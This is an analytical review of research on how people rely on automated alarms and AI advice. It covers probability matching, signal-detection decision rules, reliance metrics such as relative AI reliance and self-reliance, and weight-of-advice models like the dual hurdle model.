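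Whether a group looks well calibrated depends on which rate is compared with the PPV. In the group whose alarm had a PPV of 0.57, blind compliance matched the PPV almost exactly, but the estimated following rate was 76%, which is far too high. As a check on that estimate, the same assumptions predict that this group would respond correctly to 73% of alarms, and the students responded correctly to 70%. The least reliable alarm shows the reverse pattern. Mean blind compliance was only a third of the PPV, but the estimated following rate was 17%, close to the PPV of 18%. Ten students who nearly always checked and six who nearly always ignored the alarm contributed to that match.

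The strategies again took time to form. At a PPV of 0.57, the number of people who nearly always complied rose from three in the first quarter to eight in the last, while mean blind compliance rose from 0.30 to 0.53. At a PPV of 0.18, the number who nearly always ignored the alarm rose from none to six. The measures of spread reported for these rates must be standard deviations, although the dissertation labels them standard errors. The final value in the 0.57 group is 0.42, and a standard error of that size among 25 people would imply a standard deviation of 2.1, which is impossible for rates between 0 and 1.

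Average trust hid a similar divergence. Students rated their trust in the aid after every trial, and Schuler found no significant change in the mean from quarter to quarter, perhaps because rises in some students cancelled falls in others. The standard deviation of trust supports this explanation, as it was higher in the last quarter than in the first in all five groups. In the 0.57 group, it rose from 0.16 to 0.26, while the mean rose only from 0.57 to 0.58.

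Schuler estimated that each check lowered the tracking score by almost four points, while five points were at stake in detecting a threat. By that estimate, the best policy was always to comply at PPVs of 0.57 and 0.67 and always to ignore the alarm at the three lower PPVs, and checking was never worthwhile. At a PPV of 0.46, none of the 25 students had settled on always ignoring the alarm, and 13 nearly always checked. The estimate may be too high, because it compares tracking scores on trials with and without a check. If weaker trackers checked more often, their lower scores would be wrongly attributed to checking.

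### Telling operators how reliable the alarm is

Perhaps people would match the PPV if they knew it. The students in this experiment had to infer it from feedback, and some may have complied or checked all the time because they had misjudged it. Schuler tested this with 78 students, all using the alarm with a PPV of 0.67. One third received no figures, and Schuler reused their data from the experiment above. Another third received the PPV and NPV as percentages, and the rest received them as frequencies, such as the number of true alarms out of a given total.

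By the last quarter, mean blind compliance was 0.55 without figures, 0.57 with percentages and 0.55 with frequencies. Individual strategies were nearly as similar across the three groups. Of the 26 students in each group, seven, eight and seven nearly always complied, and seven, seven and four nearly always checked. No one nearly always ignored the alarm. Students with figures settled into their behaviour somewhat sooner, but knowing the PPV did not lead them to comply with two thirds of alarms.

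Schuler also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 60 students used two alarms, with PPVs of 0.54 and 0.78, for 50 trials each. All the students received some information about the alarms' accuracy. In the second half of the trials with the better alarm, mean blind compliance was between 0.52 and 0.59, depending on the kind of information. Fifteen students complied with nearly every alarm and 19 checked nearly every one, so only the other 26 might have been matching.

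Together with the first Berlin experiment, in which every student had seen the alarm's true record, these results make ignorance of that record an unlikely explanation for the shortage of matchers. Information may still have affected particular individuals, since each group had only 20 or 26 members.

### What trends across groups can identify

A researcher without individual records might look for matching by testing whether compliance rises in step with reliability. To do this, Schuler started from 20,485 publications and found 22 studies in which people used an imperfect diagnostic aid while doing a second task. Twelve of them supplied 93 averages of blind compliance, which rose by 0.74 points for every one-point rise in PPV. In the three studies that reported the share of alarms people checked, that share fell by 0.52 points for every one-point rise in PPV.

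The first slope is somewhat lower than the one-for-one rise that matching predicts, but even a slope of one would not have shown that individuals match. In Schuler's own experiment, mean blind compliance in the last quarter rose by 48 percentage points, from 0.06 to 0.54, while the PPV rose by 49. Much of that increase came from more people complying with nearly every alarm, up from none of the 25 at the lowest PPV to seven at the highest.

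In the meta-analysis, the trend lines for complying and checking also cross at a PPV of about 0.7. Schuler reads this as the point where operators switch from checking alarms to following them blindly. But the lines would also cross if equal numbers of operators always complied and always checked, with nobody switching. The group with a PPV of 0.67 was roughly like this, with seven of each.

Some of the studies had no way to determine whether people had looked at the evidence, so they reported only how often people agreed with an alarm. In these studies, agreement rose by 0.81 points per point of PPV. Schuler points out that people who can always see the evidence will agree with a better aid more often simply because it is right more often. A slope close to one in such a study might therefore come entirely from people who pay no attention to the aid's reliability. Schuler treats this as a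 limit of pooled data and suggests asking researchers for their raw records, since the published averages cannot show how many operators used each strategy.

*Knowing When to Pass* (Elder et al., 2022) tested whether people also match the reliability of AI advice. Participants bet on whether their team would win a series of basketball games, with pay depending on the results. They received recommendations from a highly reliable AI, a less reliable AI, or neither. A matching model fitted their compliance, here meaning following advice to bet, with the less reliable AI but not with the highly reliable one. It did not fit how they followed either AI's advice to pass.

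Even the one match may be a coincidence. Elder et al. found no effect of reliability on compliance, although people relied more on advice to pass when the AI was better. If people follow advice to bet at about the same rate whatever its quality, that rate will match the reliability of some AI. A match that disappears when reliability changes is therefore weak evidence that people adjust to reliability. The test also looked at each condition as a whole, so it doesn't show whether any single bettor followed the AI at the matching rate.

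### Why the first study found so many matchers

The largest part of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. As Manzey and colleagues describe the 1995 study, it counted students as extreme only if they responded to all alarms or to none. Someone who responded to 19 alarms out of 20 would not be extreme by that definition, but would be under the 90% cutoff in the later work. If the 1995 study counted everyone else as a matcher, its figure of 90% matchers is an upper limit. Manzey and colleagues also note that the 1995 students, like their own, tended to respond more often than the reliability of the alarms warranted, which is a reason to doubt that all the "matchers" had response rates close to the PPV.

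Access to evidence also affects the results, but partly because of how researchers classify responses. In Bliss's 2003 comparison, people seemed less extreme when they could check alarms, but there was no category for people who check every alarm, who are as consistent as those who follow or ignore every one. People who check every alarm also act on the same share of alarms as are true, so an experimenter who records only final responses would mistake them for matchers. In Schuler's five groups, 45 of 125 students nearly always checked in the last quarter. If the students in 1995 had any way of telling true alarms from false ones, some of their apparent matching could have been checking.

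Workload is a less promising explanation. The fourth Berlin experiment and the 1995 study both kept people busy, and in Berlin the extra work made responses more extreme. If the demanding task in 1995 had any effect, it should therefore have produced more all-or-none responding, not less.

Practice could account for some of the difference. Of the 41 students in Schuler and Yang's study, the number between the extremes fell from 18 to 10 over the session, so measuring early will show more apparent matchers than measuring late. A rate for the whole session can also hide a change of strategy. An operator who acts on the first 70 of 100 alarms and ignores the remaining 30 has a following rate of 70% without matching at any point. Schuler raises a similar objection to the Berlin experiments, where a change of strategy within a block could also make someone look mixed.

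The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues is the best pure test of matching among these, because its students knew the PPV and had no evidence to check. In its three middle groups, where a matcher would not look like an all-or-none responder, at most 17 of the 34 students could have been matchers, and on average those 17 responded too often for matching. But there were only about a dozen students for each alarm, and the symmetrical payoffs rewarded an all-or-none policy. In Schuler's experiment, 51 of 125 students ended without a near-constant strategy, and some of them may have matched. Schuler proposes that future studies count as a matcher anyone whose compliance is within ten points of the PPV. That count would have to use blind compliance, because an ordinary following rate would include people who check every alarm.

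## Decision rules that give the same following rate

An individual operator's following rate still leaves open which recommendations that person follows, and so how many decisions they get right.

Suppose that an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An operator follows 80 of its recommendations and gives the opposite answer to the other 20. Let *w* be the number of wrong recommendations that the operator follows. Then 80 − *w* of the followed recommendations are right. The aid made 20 mistakes, so the operator overrode 20 − *w* of them, and the opposite of a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is right. In total,

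correct decisions = (80 − *w*) + (20 − *w*) = 100 − 2*w*

Since *w* can be anything from 0 to 20, the operator's accuracy can be anything from 60% to 100%. Someone who chose which 80 recommendations to follow at random would follow about 16 wrong ones and get about 68 decisions right. The operator beats the aid's own 80% only if *w* is below 10, meaning more than half of the 20 overrides correct a mistake.

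*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives this range for any following rate and any aid that does better than chance. For an aid that is right 80% of the time, the best and worst possible accuracies are 40 points apart at every following rate from 20% to 80%. The gap shrinks above 80%, and an operator who follows 95% of recommendations will be right between 75% and 85% of the time. A following rate equal to the aid's accuracy is therefore among the least informative about decision quality.

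Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which is 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given following rate and 1 for the best. The score still depends partly on the following rate. With the same aid, an operator who follows 80% of recommendations at random scores 0.2, and one who follows 50% at random scores 0.5, although neither can tell good advice from bad.

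### Rules for combining two opinions

Operators rarely choose at random, because they usually have some evidence of their own. Signal detection theory describes how well they can use it. In this theory, each case gives the operator some amount of evidence, which is higher on average when a signal is present than when it is absent. The operator answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and researchers estimate it from a person's answers:

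d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of signals to which the person says "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for non-signals. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If signals are present half the time and the person favours neither answer, a d′ of 0 means 50% accuracy, 2 means 84% and 3 means 93%.

An operator with a d′ of 2 who ignores an aid with a d′ of 3 will still agree with it on 80% of cases if their errors are unrelated. Any agreement beyond that depends on the operator's decision rule.

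Under optimal weighting, the aid reports how strong its evidence is, and the operator adds this to their own evidence, giving more weight to the more sensitive of the two. The team's sensitivity is then √(2² + 3²) = 3.61. (The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, leaves out the squares. That would give 2.24, which is worse than the aid alone.)

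Most aids say only "yes" or "no". An operator can still combine such an answer with their own evidence by using a contingent criterion, which means demanding less evidence for a "yes" after the aid says "yes" and more after it says "no". The best size for this shift depends on the aid's predictive value, here 0.933:

shift = ln(0.067 / 0.933) / 2 = −1.32 standard deviations after a "yes", and +1.32 after a "no"

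The team's hit rate is an average of two cases, weighted by how often the aid catches a signal and how often it misses one. With Φ for the share of a normal curve below a given point, *Online Supplement 1*, a technical note on the best possible aided d′, gives a formula that works out here as

hit rate = Φ(1 + 1.32) × 0.933 + Φ(1 − 1.32) × 0.067 = 0.949

The false-alarm rate is 0.051 by the same reasoning, so the team's d′ is 3.27.

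Other rules do not use the strength of the operator's evidence. Under "best decides", the more sensitive of the operator and the aid makes every decision, so this operator would always follow the aid. Under discrete deference, the operator follows the aid in a fixed share *q* of disagreements, chosen at random. The team's hit rate is *q* times the aid's hit rate plus (1 − *q*) times the operator's, and its false-alarm rate is calculated the same way. The coin-flip rule sets *q* to 0.5, and probability matching, as Bartlett and McCarley use the term, sets *q* to the aid's accuracy.

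The table compares these rules for the same operator and aid. It also includes a cautious contingent criterion, which moves by 0.55 standard deviations instead of 1.32, and a rule in which the operator ignores their own evidence and overrides the aid at random.

| Rule | Team d′ | Accuracy | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.61 | 96.4% | 95% |
| Contingent criterion, best shift | 3.27 | 94.9% | 97% |
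| Best decides | 3.00 | 93.3% | 100% |
| Probability matching | 2.91 | 92.7% | 99% |
| Contingent criterion, cautious shift | 2.83 | 92.2% | 90% |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | 88.7% | 90% |
| Random overrides | 2.03 | 84.5% | 90% |

Operators using any of the last three rules follow the aid 90% of the time, but the random overrider makes twice as many mistakes as the cautious one. Operators using either of the two best rules follow the aid more often than it is right. An operator who used the best contingent criterion would therefore look slightly overtrusting if judged by how closely their following rate matched the aid's 93% accuracy.

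### Experiments with a 93% accurate aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested which of these rules people's decisions resemble. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether images made of random blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each adult did 100 test trials alone and 100 with an aid, which they knew was right 93% of the time and which showed its judgment before each image. In the first and third experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was. In the third, participants gained or lost points for each answer. The analysis left out five people who could barely do the task unaided.

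The aid improved people's sensitivity by about half a unit of d′, but they still got only about 90% of the images right, fewer than if they had always followed it. They did no better when the aid showed the strength of its evidence. Bartlett and McCarley used each person's unaided d′ to predict their aided d′ under seven rules, then averaged the errors. Probability matching came closest, with predictions that were 0.11 too high on average. Predictions were too high by 0.29 for best decides, 0.69 for the best contingent criterion and 1.00 for optimal weighting, and too low by 0.27 for coin flip.

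Bartlett and McCarley also checked how far each "yes" or "no" from the aid had shifted people's answers, and the shifts did not fit probability matching. Participants contradicted the 93% accurate aid much more often than a probability matcher, who would almost never do so, and their criterion moved by about 1.4 standard deviations less than matching predicts. Their sensitivity had closely matched the rule's prediction, so even this measure, which is more informative than a following rate, suggested the wrong rule.

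They then fitted four models in which some quantities could vary. The two best were a contingent criterion with shifts of any size, which scored 2375, and discrete deference with any value of *q*, which scored 2374. Lower scores are better, and a difference starts to matter at three points. The estimated shifts averaged about 0.57, less than half the ideal size and almost the same as the cautious shift in the table.

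Each model had separate values for each person's sensitivity and for their criteria or deference rate. But each model applied the same kind of rule to everyone and received a single score for the whole sample, so the result doesn't show which rule any particular participant used, or whether some used one rule and some the other.

The deference model also shows how a typical value can mislead. Its estimate of the most common deference rate was 0.50, which resembles coin flipping, but the model fitted best when individual rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Bartlett and McCarley found that much variation implausible and therefore tentatively preferred the contingent criterion. The later alarm experiments weaken their argument, because operators in them ranged from never complying blindly to always doing so. However, the interval for the estimated spread had a width of zero, which is suspiciously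 precise for about a hundred people and may reflect the model's starting assumptions more than the data.

Following rates would hide most of this spread. The operator in the table agrees with the aid on 80% of cases without deferring at all, so raising the deference rate from 0 to 1 only raises the following rate from 80% to 100%. If deference rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the following rates would have a standard deviation of 6 points. A group can look uniform because its members are good at the task, even if they treat the aid in opposite ways.

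Later work suggests that one person may use more than one rule. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, asked people to tell signals from noise using numerical readings, which were harder to tell apart for some groups. They compared the contingent criterion, discrete deference and a mixture model in which a person picks one of these two rules at random on every trial. The mixture model fitted best, but the abstract does not give the number of participants each model fitted best. If the models were compared across the whole sample, the mixture model might also have fitted best if each person stuck to one rule but different people used different rules. Researchers would need models that sort people by strategy to tell these possibilities apart.

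Response times give some independent evidence that individuals switch between decision rules. Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, had people judge line lengths quickly with a reliable but imperfect aid. The timing suggested that people used only one source of information on each trial. Across trials, though, their answers depended on both the aid and the lines, so they were probably alternating between the two. An operator who did this would have a steady following rate even though their decision rule changed between trials.

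The rule that fits best also depends on the task. In *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance*, people searched for targets in a more realistic setting, again with a 93% accurate aid, and their performance was closest to that of the coin flip rule. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) varied both the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task for 127 people. Performance fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when the aid could have helped most.

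### Following the aid only when the task is hard

An operator with a contingent criterion overrides the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas one who uses discrete deference defers at random, as often on easy cases as on hard ones. Varying the difficulty from case to case can therefore help distinguish the two strategies.

In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave participants an aid that was right 70% of the time on both easier and harder images, and told them so. In the first two experiments, 55 students looked for cancer in mammograms and 32 judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. In two later experiments, people could choose whether to ask for a recommendation. Participants' own accuracy was typically about 95% on the easier images and 52% on the harder ones, so the best policy was to ignore the aid on the easier images and follow it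 on the harder ones, which people tended to do.

Such selective reliance can greatly improve accuracy without changing the following rate. Suppose that half the images are easy and that the operator's errors are unrelated to the aid's. A perfectly selective operator answers the easy images without the aid, agreeing with it on 68% of them, and follows it on all the hard ones. Their following rate is 84% and their accuracy is 82.5%. An operator who defers on a random 61% of images also has a following rate of 84%, but an accuracy of only 71%. That is slightly worse than the 73.5% they would get without an aid, because deferring loses more accuracy on easy images than it gains on hard ones.

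### Measures that separate rate from discrimination

The simplest way to show such differences is to split the following rate by whether the advice was right. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that they reject. The earlier table has three operators who follow the aid 90% of the time. The one with the cautious contingent criterion accepts 33% of the aid's wrong recommendations, the coin flipper accepts 58%, and the random overrider accepts 90%.

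Like the following rate, this split counts people who would have agreed with the aid anyway. An operator with a d′ of 2 who never looks at the aid will be counted as accepting 84% of its right recommendations and 16% of its wrong ones, which looks like excellent judgment about the advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this by asking people for an answer before showing the advice. They then count only cases in which exactly one of the two, the person's first answer or the advice, was right:

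relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

A person who ignores the aid has a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%. A person who switches to the aid's answer at random in a fixed share of disagreements has a RAIR equal to that share and an RSR equal to the rest, so the two add up to 100%. A total above 100% means the person switches to right advice more often than to wrong advice. The coin flipper scores 50% on both measures, while the operator with the cautious contingent criterion has a RAIR of about 62% and an RSR of about 80%, provided that operator judges the same evidence both times.

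The switch fraction blends the two. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it from initial disagreements only. In a yes-or-no task, if the aid is right in a share *π* of those disagreements,

switch fraction = *π* × RAIR + (1 − *π*) × (1 − RSR)

It therefore has the same flaw as the following rate, since many pairs of RAIR and RSR produce the same number.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was right on half. People who saw only the AI's verdict had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. They therefore switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they were reluctant to switch at all and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could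 recognise wrong advice, but these rates suggest otherwise.

For people who also saw which words had influenced the AI, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR fell slightly, to 69%. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did not just make people switch more often in general, since that would have lowered RSR significantly. But a statistically insignificant fall is weak evidence that RSR did not fall. Their accuracy figures support the argument better. Advice raised accuracy by 2.5 points with explanations and lowered it by 1.6 points without them, a significant difference. Switching more often regardless of whether the AI was right could not have raised accuracy, because the AI was right on only half of these reviews and people were right on slightly more than half.

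The results of other studies of explanations look more like changes in the following rate. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment with 126 people, explanations shown with confidence scores did the opposite, raising RSR and lowering RAIR. Both patterns would appear if people became more or less willing to switch without becoming better at judging advice. Reporting only the measure that improved would make either result look like progress.

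Combining right and wrong advice into one score can have the same effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another, but did not measurably change how well people told right advice from wrong. If an aid is right more than half the time, following it more often will raise such a score even if people's judgment does not improve.

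RAIR and RSR require a person's first answer, which many real jobs never record, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that giving one may anchor people to it. Both measures also lose information when researchers average them over people. A mean RAIR of 30% and a mean RSR of 70%, very close to those of the hotel-review group without explanations, could come from people who all switch to the AI's answer at random 30% of the time, or from a group in which 30% always switch and 70% never do. Means of 60% on both measures could come from people who are all slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad, or from a group in which one in five does so perfectly and the rest switch at random half the time. Individual scores would distinguish these groups if they were precise enough, but with 16 reviews each score is based on only about four cases.

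### Separating the cost of a wrong rate from the cost of poor discrimination

Counting every accepted mistake as over-reliance also blames people for following advice that was probably right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare operators with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and can still be unlucky. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the operator sides with the AI, and split the operator's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and is the shortfall that would remain if the operator kept the same reliance level but chose the best cases in which to side with the AI. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from siding with the AI in the wrong cases.

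Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI has a 90% chance of being right in 60 of them and a 30% chance in the other 40, and a careful observer could tell the two groups apart. The rational policy is to side with the AI in the 60 cases and with the person in the 40, which gives 54 + 28 = 82 right answers and a reliance level of 60%. Always siding with the AI gives 66 right answers, and always siding with the person gives 34.

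An operator who sides with the AI in a random 60% of cases gets about 53 right. That is the ideal level of reliance, so there is no reliance loss, and the whole shortfall of 28.8 answers is discrimination loss. An operator who sides with the AI in all 60 of the good cases and 20 of the bad ones gets 74 right, with a reliance loss of 8 answers and no discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the largest possible gain from combining the person and the AI, compared with the better of the two alone. Here that gain is 16 answers.

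The split can be badly wrong if researchers calculate it from a group's pooled decisions. In a worked example, Guo and colleagues treat 4,000 decisions by 200 people as one dataset when they estimate the score of always following the better source. Suppose researchers also calculated the reliance level from pooled decisions, in a group where 60% of people always side with the AI and 40% never do. The pooled level would be 60%, the ideal level, and the group would average 53.2 right answers.

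| | Calculated for the pool | Calculated for each person, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | 0 | 28.8 |
| Discrimination loss | 28.8 | 0 |

Every member of this group does as well as anyone could at their own reliance level, so the whole loss comes from those levels being too high or too low. A reader who saw only the pooled figures might conclude that people need help recognising good advice, perhaps through better explanations. Pooling can make reliance losses look like discrimination losses, but not the reverse, because the best achievable score rises more and more slowly, and then falls, as reliance increases. The best achievable score at the group's average reliance level is therefore at least as high as the average of the best achievable scores at each person's own level.

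### Comparing a real drop in reliance with a random one

Researchers can also test whether a change in following involves better judgment by simulating the same change without any judgment. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, did this in a field experiment with 450 freelancers hired through Upwork. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time. When the two disagreed, the worker could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. A personnel specialist would help decide who got more work at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched.

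Being watched made people switch to the AI's answer less often, on 26.2% of all images instead of 30.5%, a relative drop of 14%. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1% for the other group, although the two groups' first answers were equally accurate.

The watched workers might have become more selective about when to follow the AI and still lost some accuracy, so Almog cancelled a random 14% of the unwatched workers' switches for comparison. This lowered the unwatched workers' average gain from the AI from 23.8 points to 20.4, close to the watched workers' gain of 20.3. On average, then, the watched workers' extra refusals reduced the gain about as much as random refusals would have.

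Almog also observed that the answers people kept after rejecting advice were less accurate in the watched group, and suggested that their judgment may even have become worse. The lower accuracy doesn't show this, because randomly cancelling some switches to the advice would have the same effect. Most of the cancelled switches were to right answers, so cancelling them adds wrong answers to the ones people kept.

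The result fits poorly with Almog's model of the workers. In the model, a worker switches when their confidence in their first answer is below a threshold, and being watched lowers the threshold. Workers would then give up the switches they had been least sure about, where their own answer had the best chance of being right. This should reduce accuracy less than giving up switches at random. The similar losses look more like discrete deference, unless the workers' confidence poorly predicted their accuracy. The comparison is not precise enough to rule out a little selectivity.

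It also compares group averages. If one worker in seven had stopped switching and the rest had not changed, the group would have shown the same 14% drop and roughly the same loss of accuracy. Almog rules out that extreme case by showing that every worker gained from the AI. But the same drop could have come from two workers in seven halving their switching, or from all of them cutting it by a seventh. Each worker took part in only one condition, so we can't compare how the same person behaved when watched and unwatched.

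## Numerical advice: what an average weight of 30% conceals

An operator who gets yes-or-no advice can only accept or reject it. When the advice is a number, such as a sales forecast, the operator can also move part of the way towards it. Psychologists study this with the judge–advisor system, in which a person makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final answer. Their usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

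weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), a person first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means keeping the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means adopting the advice.

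The classic studies commonly found mean weights of 20% to 30%. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found higher means of 32% when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

If two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for each to give the other's estimate is 50%. Psychologists therefore interpret lower average weights as egocentric discounting, a bias in which people give their own opinion too much weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two common explanations, that people stay anchored to their first number and that they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the advisor's. The anchoring explanation suggests that people consider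 the advice but adjust too little, though a low average doesn't show that anyone does this.

### Same mean, different accuracy

Suppose that people decline the advice in 50% of their answers, adopt it in 10% and split the difference in the other 40%. The mean weight is

0.50 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.30

although no single answer has a weight of 0.30. Declining 70% of the time and adopting 30% of the time gives the same mean.

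When operators can't check yes-or-no advice, their mean following rate is enough to work out their mean accuracy. The mean weight of numerical advice is not. Suppose that the person and the advisor are equally accurate, with unrelated errors and an average squared error of 1 each. An answer with weight *w* then has an expected squared error of (1 − *w*)² + *w*². Over many answers with a mean weight of μ, this becomes

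mean squared error = 1 − 2μ + 2μ² + 2 × (variance of the weights)

provided that people can't tell which of the two estimates is better in a particular case.

| Answers | Mean weight | Variance of weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All move 30% of the way | 0.30 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 50% decline, 10% adopt, 40% split the difference | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 70% decline, 30% adopt | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

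Always splitting the difference would give 0.50. People who all move 30% of the way get most of the available benefit, so training them to move further would help little. The people in the last row get no benefit.

### Soll and Larrick's three peaks

In *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), Jack Soll and Richard Larrick examined the whole distribution of weights. Their participants estimated quantities such as the average salary of graduates from different business schools, saw another person's estimate and could then revise their own. The weights had three peaks, at 0, around 0.5 and at 1. Over four experiments, participants chose one of the two estimates in close to half of the cases and averaged them equally in about a fifth. In most of the rest, they moved by some other fraction.

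Soll and Larrick also worked out when choosing is sensible. Their PAR model compares choosing with averaging on the basis of three quantities: the probability (P) that a person detects which source is more accurate, the difference in ability (A) between the two, and the redundancy (R) of their estimates, meaning how far they share the same errors. A version in squared errors shows how these interact. Let the better source have an average squared error of 1 and the worse one *v*, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

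averaging: (1 + *v* + 2ρ√*v*) / 4

choosing: *P* + (1 − *P*) × *v*

If the errors are unrelated and *v* is below 3, averaging is more accurate than always choosing the better source. If *v* is 4, so that the worse source typically errs by twice as much, averaging gives 1.25, and a chooser has to pick the better source more than 92% of the time to beat it. Shared errors make averaging less useful. With the same *v* and a correlation of 0.5, averaging gives 1.75, and picking the better source 75% of the time matches it.

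Soll and Larrick found that people often chose one estimate when averaging would have served them better. Ignorance of averaging is only part of the reason, because in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants averaged when combining other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy.

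The PAR model leaves out unequal weights, which can beat both strategies. If a person's squared error is 4 and the advisor's is 1, with no shared errors, the best weight of advice is 0.8 and gives a squared error of 0.80. But to use this weight, the person needs to know roughly how much better the advisor is.

### The dual hurdle model

Mark Himmelstein's dual hurdle model, published in 2022, treats the response to advice as two steps. The person first declines, adopts or compromises, and only someone who compromises goes on to decide how far to move:

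weight = 0 with probability η₁ (decline)

weight = 1 with probability η₂ (adopt)

weight between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − η₁ − η₂ (compromise)

The first two probabilities depend on predictors *x*, such as the source of the advice or its distance from the first estimate:

η₁ = exp(β₁*x*) / [1 + exp(β₁*x*) + exp(β₂*x*)]

η₂ = exp(β₂*x*) / [1 + exp(β₁*x*) + exp(β₂*x*)]

Here exp(β₁*x*) is the odds of declining rather than compromising, and exp(β₂*x*) is the odds of adopting rather than compromising. In the 50–10–40 example, these odds are 1.25 and 0.25.

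For compromises, the weight follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1. Its mean *m* and its precision φ, which is higher when the weights cluster more tightly, have their own equations:

*m* = 1 / [1 + exp(−β₃*x*)]

φ = exp(β₄*x*)

The mean weight over all answers is therefore

η₂ + (1 − η₁ − η₂) × *m*

This is a mixture whose components are kinds of response. A rise in the mean from 0.30 to 0.36 could come from the first step, if adoption rose from 10% to 16% and declining fell from 50% to 44%. It could also come from the second, if people who compromised moved 65% of the way to the advice instead of 50%. Each step has its own coefficients, so an analyst can use the model to distinguish these explanations.

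Himmelstein and Budescu call the first step a low-effort decision and the second a high-effort judgment. These labels are an interpretation, because the weights don't measure effort, but the separation of the two steps doesn't depend on the labels.

The model was also applied to three earlier studies, including *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), in which Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. In the reanalysis, the higher average weight came from both laypeople and experts adopting an algorithm's advice outright more often, not from moving further towards it when they compromised.

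The second dataset came from *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), which compared how persuasive the two kinds of advice were. The new model revealed a preference for algorithms in long-term forecasts, again in the first step, which the original analysis had not detected.

The third reanalysis gives the traditional account more support. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports that participants gave less weight to advice that was very close to their first estimate or very far from it. In the experiment that Himmelstein and Budescu describe, participants estimated distances between European capitals. Himmelstein and Budescu attribute the low weight of close advice to people declining it, but they attribute the general discounting of advice to the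 second step, where people who compromised tended to favour their own number. In these data, then, at least part of the low mean came from people moving too little.

All three datasets had three peaks, but the mix of responses varies widely between studies. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) applied the same model to more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A mix like the 50–10–40 example can therefore occur, but it isn't typical.

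### Different people or the same person on different occasions

Three peaks in the pooled answers could mean that some people always decline, some always adopt and some always compromise, or that each person does all three at different times. If the proportions are 50%, 10% and 40% in both cases, the pooled distributions are identical.

As with alarms, repeated answers from the same people distinguish fixed strategies from random switching. When each person's weights are averaged over 100 answers, the standard deviation of those averages across people is 0.33 with fixed strategies and about 0.03 with random switching.

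The spread of personal means can't distinguish people who switch between strategies from people who always move 30% of the way toward the advice, because in either group everyone's mean can be close to 30%. Researchers also need each person's own distribution, which has separate peaks for a switcher and a single peak for someone who always moves 30%.

Real participants seem to fall between the two extremes. *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others* (Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich, 2017) reports that some of Soll and Larrick's participants often ignored advice, some consistently averaged, and some mixed the two. In the paper's own first study, 191 students each estimated 100 distances between capitals, with advice from one person of median accuracy. The mean weight on advice was 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across students.

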